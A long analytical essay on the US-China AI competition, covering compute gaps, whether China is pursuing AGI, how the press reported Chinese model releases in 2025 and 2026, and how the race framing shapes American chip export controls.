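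National totals also include a great deal of compute that never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and cloud companies rent chips to ordinary businesses. American frontier developers also have far more paying customers to serve than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If a larger share of American compute goes to serving customers, the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in the totals, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

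A single training run can also use a small share of a country's computing power. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, the predecessor of R1, took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips. About 1,900 chips could do that in two months, and China had legally bought roughly 116,000 H800s. Corvino suspects that Chinese companies understate such figures and added 50%, but the run would still need fewer than 3% of those H800s. Failed runs and experiments require additional compute, and a shortage of chips probably does the most harm there, because a developer with less compute can test fewer ideas.

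More efficient methods let a developer reach a given score with less compute, and published methods are available to both countries. Distillation especially helps the follower. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers benefits from some of the compute Anthropic used, without owning or renting the chips. Neither method helps much with serving the finished model to users. A shortage of compute may therefore cause slow service, usage limits or lost customers before it affects benchmark scores.

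If the small gap in scores between American and Chinese models is mainly due to time lags, it should widen in 2027 as developers start using the chips bought with the 2025 investment. If efficiency and distillation matter more, Chinese models could stay within a few months of the frontier despite the growing difference in compute, as long as their developers can still get answers from American models.

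## Whether the two countries are running the same race

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on what the two countries are trying to achieve. If both mainly want AI to run factories and hospitals better, the follower gets most of the same benefits a little later. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that Washington's strategy instead assumes a race to AGI that will give the winner a permanent advantage. He accepts that the competition is real but doubts key parts of this view.

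### How a few months could be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the reasoning behind the finish line the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, AI systems first take over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on how fast people can work. The leader's systems soon reach superintelligence, surpassing the best human minds in every field. The leader then uses them to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could easily neutralise its opponents and shut down their AI programmes.

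Once AI does the research, the gap in ability between the leader and everyone else can only grow, as the doctrine says, but the gap in time need not. Suppose the follower takes exactly the same path seven months later. If the amount of research AI can do doubles every seven months, the leader can do twice as much as the follower. If automation cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader can eventually do 128 times as much (2⁷), but it is still seven months ahead.

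A leader that did nothing with this advantage would see its rival reach the same level seven months later. The doctrine therefore depends on what a government could do, and would dare to do, in those seven months. A sceptical commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow an American breakthrough unless the advantage is immediately decisive. But a follower with much less compute might progress more slowly after automation, and its lag, measured in months, would then grow too.

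### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "fiction"

The best-known critique of this view is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared as a book chapter in 2026. He calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and he sees little sign that China is trying. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says the existing AGI race is mostly between US-based companies.

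He disputes the strong version of the story, in which AI speeds up AI research and the leader turns its lead into a "durable advantage". He claims that China isn't currently pursuing such an advantage. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI as they do over other important technologies, and he even considers it plausible that AI will one day let a leader make its advantage permanent.

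Part of his evidence is that almost only Western companies and commentators promote the strong version, but that can't show what China is doing. His 2025 essay with the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, gives more direct evidence. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They also found no sign of major investment in an AGI version of the Manhattan Project. They say Beijing mainly wants companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports.

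### What Chinese policy documents say

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer reports that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. On AGI, the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". An article by China's top economic planning body in People's Daily compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

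Transformer also found that, as of May 2026, the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because the US government hasn't pooled its country's compute either. American companies are pursuing AGI with their own chips and rented ones, and Chinese companies could do the same.

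Some of the disagreement over Chinese documents is about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Transformer translates it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and considers it less loaded than "AGI", since it suggests a tool with many uses. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET disagree. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often adding "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

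Hannas and Chang have the better evidence about the full term, but the adjective *tongyong* also has an ordinary meaning. In June 2025 China's industry ministry told officials to plan for "general" large models alongside models for particular industries. There the word seems to mean only that a model isn't designed for one industry.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, treats that meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. It makes the fullest documentary case that Beijing wants AGI, but it often reads too much into its sources. It describes the AI+ Initiative as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although the document doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. It also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided the Chinese term for AGI, even though it quotes the term from the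 2017 plan.

The Jamestown Foundation is more convincing about the AGI work that parts of the Chinese state have funded. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" and for pooling compute from several cloud providers. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into subfields. The consultancy Sinolytics takes a middle position in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), noting that AGI is not an official national goal but that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, explicitly discussed it in April 2023.

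Even a single speech can support both sides. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which the Jamestown Foundation reads as tacit support for AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* quotes other remarks by Xi, on combining AI with industry and using China's data, as evidence that he puts adoption first. Xi's remarks ranged from basic theory to factory upgrades, so they are a poor guide to whether he would choose AGI or adoption if he could not have both.

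### Kyle Chan's three contests

Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Chinese companies are mostly competing at other things. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, he contrasts them with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. He describes three contests:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese developers try to get more from limited chips and memory. One method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely and can halve the memory it needs.
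- **Adoption.** Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and their makers hope to earn money from related services. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
- **Physical machines.** Chinese companies are putting AI into cars, delivery drones, humanoid robots and phones that can operate apps for their owners. China can build such machines cheaply and in large numbers.

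Chan attributes this pattern partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since Chinese companies can't match American spending on compute. He told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Perhaps his best evidence is that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to favour its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was close and would settle the contest would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing's decision fits a government preparing for a long rivalry, in which depending on American chips would be a weakness.

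The three contests are harder to separate from AGI than Chan's account suggests. A company short of chips would also need efficient methods to reach AGI. Robots may be part of the attempt too, since CSET reports that several leading Chinese scientists consider "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, the most likely route to an early form of AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state-funded institutes exploring this route. CSET concludes that China is pursuing widespread adoption and AGI at the same time.

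The American government's aims are also closer to China's than talk of an AGI race implies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", in line with David Sacks's view that winning means spreading American technology. In both countries, officials have mostly talked about adoption, while some leading companies have talked about AGI. President Trump did not define winning in his September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

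### The case that China is a serious competitor

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty in September 2025 and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. An essay on the website Personal Learnings quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, as saying that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is. Moonshot's founder said he chose the company's name because reaching AGI was his "moonshot". Chan also counts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the exceptions to his account. These exceptions cover at least four major companies and include much of China's frontier AI companies.

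Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less than their stated ambitions would require. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison shows that Zhipu has less money, but Zhipu could still be trying to win. It is also weak evidence about Alibaba, which can pay for AI from its other businesses.

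Published plans may also leave out what a government intends. China's 2017 plan openly aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but a state that hoped to use superintelligence against its rivals would have good reason to keep that secret. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on documents, but a government's silence doesn't prove that it has such an aim. Its behaviour is better evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, observes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies were still releasing open-weight models that year, although Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best ones private.

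Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes perhaps the strongest recent case for worrying about China's position, and it doesn't depend on China wanting AGI. The paper even objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over four things: the most capable models, their use at home, their spread abroad and political stability while the economy changes. It considers model capability the most important, since better models help with much of the rest.

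Military use is one reason intentions might matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests. According to Anthropic, China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and a government could put a new capability into use in "weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, even to sell coding services, the Communist Party would have been first to use a system that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, both of which would benefit it commercially. It thinks these measures could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

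Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic had moved its date for transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028, and that people have long predicted AGI was two years away. His criticism of the date is unfair because Anthropic's paper expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, so they could still arrive in 2027.

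Ding's better objection is that armies and economies are slow to make use of new technology. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so China might be slow to benefit even from models as good as America's. A reader objected that Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself.

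How much a short lead matters probably depends on what the AI is used for. Anthropic reports that, with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could presumably also move quickly, since using a hacking tool doesn't require building factories or retraining an army. A lead of a few months could therefore matter in cyberwarfare but make little difference to military logistics. ChinAI partly concedes that a short lead could matter in the case of Mythos Preview, because Chinese rules might require a company to report the software flaws it discovers to the government.

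### Whether belief in a race could start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could come true. A government that has no wish to race may start anyway if it thinks its rival already has. Suppose racing costs *c*, counting the money, the accidents and the hostility it causes, and holding back while the other side races costs *L*. If a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is racing, joining in seems worthwhile when

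*p* > *c* / *L*

A suspicion of just over 10% is enough if *L* is ten times *c*, and just over 1% is enough if *L* is a hundred times *c*. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises *L*, and anything one government does that looks like racing raises the other's *p*. Two governments that would both prefer to hold back could still race because neither can be sure that the other will hold back.

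The formula assumes that a government gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If the gains from winning alone outweigh the drawbacks, each government will race whatever it believes about the other, and correcting the race narrative will not stop them. People who think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance may well believe the gains are that large.

There is some evidence that each side reacts to the other. American fears of losing an AI race took hold after China published its AI plan in 2017. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, although nobody had shown that China had such a program. In July 2025 Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its "Winning the Race" plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan's opening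 line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence of an effect on China, but it is one person's remark.

Other Chinese moves could be reactions to the race story, but each has another possible explanation. Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity" came three months after DeepSeek's R1, whose success gave Beijing a separate reason to be more ambitious. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China had warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, but the reported reason was fear that Americans would detain them or press them for secrets. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. The analyst was alarmed by what the model could do and might have been just as alarmed without any American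 talk of a race.

Some events of 2025 and 2026 do not fit an escalating race to superintelligence. Washington allowed more chip sales to China, Beijing rejected some of the chips, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear to be racing but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

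Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks it is dangerous for the two governments to have different ideas of what they are competing for. If one thinks AI is an ordinary technology and the other thinks it will decide who rules the world, each may badly misjudge what the other is willing to risk. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had had vastly different views of how destructive the weapons were.

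## Headlines of 2025 and 2026 set against the measurements

Between January 2025 and November 2026, news outlets described Chinese AI as a Sputnik-style shock, as almost level with American AI, as eight months behind it and as facing a "dire future". The measured gap changed much less. Estimates based on item response theory put it at about eight months in December 2025 and May 2026, and at five or six months in July 2026. The narrowing may be real, but it is far too gradual to explain the swings in the headlines.

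The five episodes below all attracted a lot of attention, so they cannot show how often reporters get the gap wrong. A random sample would include many releases that reporters described accurately or ignored. Nobody appears to have published readership figures for both the original stories and the corrections. A rough substitute is to see which version later articles repeat.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

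DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply a week later. *DeepSeek’s AI*, a commentary on the coverage from the Australian university site Monash Lens, quotes reports that Nvidia alone lost $600 billion in value. Some commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", a comparison that think tanks soon disputed. Reporters also wrote that DeepSeek had used only 2,000 Nvidia chips, while its leading American competitors used 16,000.

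The most famous number was a training cost of less than $6 million. It came from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It said in the paper that this covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek's figure was therefore plausible for what it described, but it left out salaries, failed attempts and the purchase of the chips. It was not the cost of developing R1 or comparable with an American company's whole budget. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which at a hypothetical $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million, nine times DeepSeek's figure.

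The claim that R1 came close to the best American models held up better, at least in Arena's user votes, although open-weight models then fell further behind on benchmarks. Investors' fear that cheap training would reduce demand for chips has not come true so far, and capital spending on AI has risen to nearly $1 trillion a year.

DeepSeek's own paper contained the correction to the cost story before the story appeared. Monash Lens also noted early on that people had questioned both the number of chips and the true investment, but the story lasted. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 18 months later, *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that it had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy. This time, though, the South China Morning Post noted directly under the headline that analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising.

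A Monash Lens commentary warned readers about hype, but it also raised the possibility that DeepSeek had timed its announcement to follow President Trump's $500 billion AI infrastructure plan and so emphasise China's superiority. In fact, R1 came out on 20 January, the day before Trump announced the plan. The commentary is more persuasive on why first impressions matter. It gives the example of Dolly the cloned sheep, whose announcement in 1997 raised fears that soon led many governments to ban human cloning, although there was no evidence that it was possible.

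### The AI Index, April 2026

Stanford HAI published its AI Index on 13 April 2026. The chapter summary, *Technical Performance* (2026), states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Caixin Global reported the next day that the gap had "largely closed", and Business Today (2026), an Indian business magazine, put it near zero in its headline. Fortune wrote more specifically that China had nearly closed the gap in "AI bot performance", and explained that this meant Arena scores.

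These outlets reported Stanford's conclusion faithfully, so much of the exaggeration came from Stanford. In the same summary, Stanford warns that companies may adapt to Arena. It also says that American and Chinese models have changed places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, a claim that Business Today, MeriTalk (2026) and China Daily all repeated. But the summary's only example is R1, which "briefly matched" the top American model, and R1 was five points behind by Stanford HAI's own figures. The summary doesn't name a Chinese model that took first place.

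Stanford HAI wrote that four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, and its list shows that these were Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. An article from UNU, the United Nations University, repeated this finding but wrongly added Alibaba and DeepSeek to the group. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time, compared with 54% for a gap of 25 points. The four companies are all American, so the mistake hid the gap between American and Chinese companies just before the article turned to that subject.

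CAISI published its eight-month estimate less than three weeks after the index came out. The estimate was no reason to retract the April stories, because CAISI and Arena measure different things, but later stories should have qualified the phrase "effectively closed." In October, China Daily quoted the phrase and the 2.7% figure again without mentioning CAISI.

### DeepSeek V4 and CAISI's verdict, May 2026

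When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it announced big improvements in knowledge, reasoning and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model about two months behind the best American models. On 1 May, CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) fairly reports CAISI's finding. The headline names the source of the estimate, and the article notes that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Readers could learn that China's best model had improved but was still well behind.

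The eight-month lag does not measure price, which many customers care about more. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with a similar overall score (749 points, against V4's 800). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

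Two reporters could have written opposite but accurate stories from this result. One could say that China's best model often did the same work for less money than a cheap American model, and the other that the Chinese model was only about as capable as one of America's small models. Neither story would need to measure the gap between the countries in months.

DeepSeek's claims seem to have stayed in news coverage longer than CAISI's result. In a September survey of Chinese models, the Associated Press (AP) described V4 as "powerful" and listed the improvements DeepSeek had announced, but left CAISI's result out of its paragraph on the model.

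### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported the same day that K3 beat the best American models on some benchmarks. The next day, International Business Times' *China Just Unveiled An AI Model That Rivals America's Best* (2026) added in its headline that Silicon Valley was "no longer clearly leading the race". Zimmermann (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner article *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

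Moonshot itself had acknowledged in its announcement that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gizmodo reported.

Public figures drew different lessons from the release. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, collected several of them within a day. David Sacks said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, contrasted $1 trillion of American spending with China's much smaller amount and wanted a congressional investigation. Benchmark scores cannot support one of these explanations over another.

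Some estimates were also ambiguous. The summary of *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said that K3 could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'", which could mean that the gap would shrink to a few weeks or that it would take a few weeks to shrink. The same week, Li reported that DeepSeek's founder estimated the gap at six to 18 months, much larger than the first headlines about K3 implied.

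On 23 July, readers could find support for either view. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, before K3's release, and quoted its analyst as saying that K3 showed another Chinese company's success "was not a one-off". The same day, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

The joint test produced contrasting headlines. The Decoder emphasised how far K3 trailed, while TechInformed emphasised that it had completed a simulated attack on a company network. Both were right, but TechInformed also explained that the simulated network had no defenders and included an intentional route for the attacker, so the successful attempt did not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.

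Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that CAISI's report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI" because it has the greatest innovators in the world. His claims went well beyond the test, since UK AISI and CAISI had examined only hacking and had called the results preliminary.

Lutnick's conclusion was probably correct. Moonshot had conceded that K3 trailed two American models, and a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put it about five months behind. But the hacking test could not establish a general lead, let alone show that American innovators were the reason for one. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published the same month, would have supported his conclusion better because it compared models' overall capabilities.

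The weakness of Lutnick's argument is easier to see when a Chinese model does well. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported in South Korea's Electronic Times in October that DeepSeek had come second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation. By Lutnick's reasoning, that result would have meant China was close to leading the world in AI.

Specialists did discuss the test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview from 31 July, Chris McGuire cited the joint assessment in response to Moonshot's claims about K3. Three days before the test, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that, according to UK AISI, the hacking gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.) His report is compatible with the joint assessment, because the gap could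 have shrunk and still be large.

### Three stories from the autumn of 2026

*As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an AP story of 15 September carried by ABC News, has a headline that ends "China closes the technology gap with the US". Later in the story, the reporters wrote that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking since July, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. They took this as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", although the ranking had never shown a Chinese lead.

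The fall from third to ninth does not prove that the gap had widened, either. A model drops six places whether the six competitors that pass it are slightly better or far better. By late October, according to 박, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth in the ranking and only three points behind the best American model. AP also reported on the stakes, including a warning from China's state security minister that criminals and hostile groups could use AI for cyberattacks and political rumours.

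On 9 October, China Daily reported the "lowest on record" gap of about 3%. It supported the story with figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had handled about 85 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) there in 30 days, more than any other model. That total is good evidence of popularity but weaker evidence of ability, because developers also choose models for their price. To its credit, China Daily also quoted two Chinese experts about the country's weaknesses. One of them, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, said China needed more original breakthroughs.

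Seven weeks later the outlook seemed to have reversed. The Information published *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* in November, and Ahmed warned in a Tom's Hardware headline on 27 November that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". A new US rule on overseas computing power and stronger safeguards against distillation had reduced Chinese developers' access to American technology, though their models had not become less capable. The Business Times reported that Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 might not launch until 2027.

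China Daily was reporting current scores, while Ahmed's headline was a forecast. The words "may fall behind" could also suggest that Chinese models were level at the time, but the figure probably came from an internal DeepSeek estimate, reported in The News International, that started from an existing lag. Anyone who read only the two headlines would have thought that China had almost caught up and then collapsed.

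### Recurring errors

The most common error was to treat one release as a national trend. Reporters tend to write about the gap when a Chinese company releases a strong model, which is also when the backward-looking gap is smallest. Suppose China's best model is four months behind at release, and the next one, released six months later, is also four months behind. Between the releases, the lag grows from four months to ten, averaging seven. A newspaper that covered only the releases would report a four-month gap every time. Each story would be accurate, but readers would underestimate the average gap by three months.

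The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. These figures do not form a trend, because the 2.7% is a share of an Arena rating, which has an arbitrary scale, while percentage points normally describe differences in test scores. On Arena's scale in March 2026, a lead of 17.5% would have been about 256 points, enough to win 81% of votes. The article's headline also presented the 23-to-1 ratio of private investment as a difference in what the two countries spend, but that ratio excludes Chinese state funds and companies' own budgets.

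News reports often present developers' own scores as if a neutral party had produced them. Companies choose which tests to publish, and none of Moonshot's 35 tests of K3 covered hacking. Reporters can address this problem by briefly attributing claims to the developer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, The Business Times wrote "Z.ai says" before the claim that the model matched others with two to three trillion parameters.

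Readers can also mistake a comparison of released models for a comparison of everything the companies have built. CAISI's chart of V4's lag is labelled as covering "publicly released" models, but its opening summary says that V4 trailed "the frontier". Digital Watch used "US frontier" in its headline. Adding "released" would at least remind readers that companies hold back some of their models.

Most of these errors make the gap look smaller. That may partly reflect the choice of episodes, since three of the five began with a Chinese release. Lutnick's post and the November headlines show that people can exaggerate the American lead just as easily when the news is good for the United States.

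### Stories that gave a fuller picture

MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, opened its report on the AI Index by saying that the gap between models had "effectively closed" and that the United States kept a strong lead in data centres and investment. Even a hurried reader would therefore learn that the indicators disagreed. MeriTalk also gave a figure of 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times any other country's total, but this is a crude measure because one site can hold far more chips than another.

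CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) did the same in its headline. The article, written for investors, also noted that state funds complicate the investment comparison. But it described some of the indicators as predictors of long-term leadership, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Reporters can also question whether the competition is a race while covering it. In spring 2025, The Week followed the headline "Is China winning the AI race?" with a second question, "Or is it playing a different game than the US?" It quoted RAND's Karson Elmgren, who said that the Chinese government was more concerned with "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading". The article still opened by comparing the competition to the space race, so it did not give the two interpretations equal prominence.

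In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the usual question of how many months behind Chinese models are now matters less than how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Reporters cannot work out that hypothetical gap from release-day scores.

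## How the race frame affects export controls

Five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the German broadcaster DW published *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), in which experts discussed whether American chip controls had worked. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the strategy had failed at many levels. A day later, Bloomberg reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, probably to train its models. If the accusation is true, K3 is better evidence that companies can get around the controls than that they don't need the chips.

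### What the controls are for

American companies need a licence to sell AI chips above certain performance limits, or machines for making advanced chips, to China. They also need one to supply firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk. Before 2018, American firms throughout the chip supply chain could sell a range of products in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

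Officials and analysts have described the purpose of the October 2022 controls differently. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists several goals, including weakening China's AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, used the language of a race. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* recounts speeches that autumn in which Sullivan said the United States wanted as large a lead as possible, not just a set distance ahead. But it also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, who has said that the controls weren't designed to preserve American dominance.

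These purposes call for different tests. If the aim was to keep chips out of weapons programmes, the gap between the two countries' chatbots is almost irrelevant. If the aim was the largest possible lead, no gap can prove that the controls succeeded, because any lead could be larger. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) rejects the second aim, arguing that there is no finish line that would give the winner ultimate power.

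### Changes from October 2022 to November 2026

Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits by designing slower chips for China. In October 2023 officials tightened the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. The H20 was weak at training but good at inference, the work of answering users' requests, which was becoming a larger part of AI computing. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 and should expect a refusal. The administration let sales resume later that year.

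Washington also tried to regulate chip sales worldwide. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted exports to about 150 countries that were neither America's closest allies nor its adversaries, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department later drafted a rule with stricter reviews for larger amounts of computing power, but it never took effect.

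In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January through the case-by-case reviews mentioned earlier. It required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. The presumption of refusal still applied to H200s shipped from other countries, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

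Triolo doubted that Beijing would let companies meet some of the conditions, such as revealing their customers. When David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China under the new policy, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By then, Washington had been arguing about the effects of such sales for at least two months.

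Enforcement became stricter during 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to verify their location. In May, the government reaffirmed in a memo that American companies could not sell Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest line, to Chinese firms. Officials had been investigating whether exporters were avoiding the ban by shipping to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. By November, a new rule had also reduced Chinese developers' access to computing power overseas.

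Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection.

Chip rules cannot prevent distillation, because a developer only needs access to an American model to collect its answers. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken the American companies' terms of service, which the companies must largely enforce themselves. The government also has some power over access to models, and in June 2026 it briefly used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two Anthropic models.

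### How one gap supports opposite policies

The Asia Society published both Triolo's essay and a direct reply to it, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which calls for tighter controls. The table lists the two essays' arguments alongside those of Anthropic, David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

| | Loosen the controls | Keep or tighten the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Triolo: Chinese companies keep releasing better models, so the controls have failed | Anthropic: tighter controls and action against distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 |
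| Large gap | Sacks and Huang: the H200 is more than 18 months behind the best chips, so America can safely sell it | The Asia Society reply: Chinese companies are short of compute, so the controls are working |

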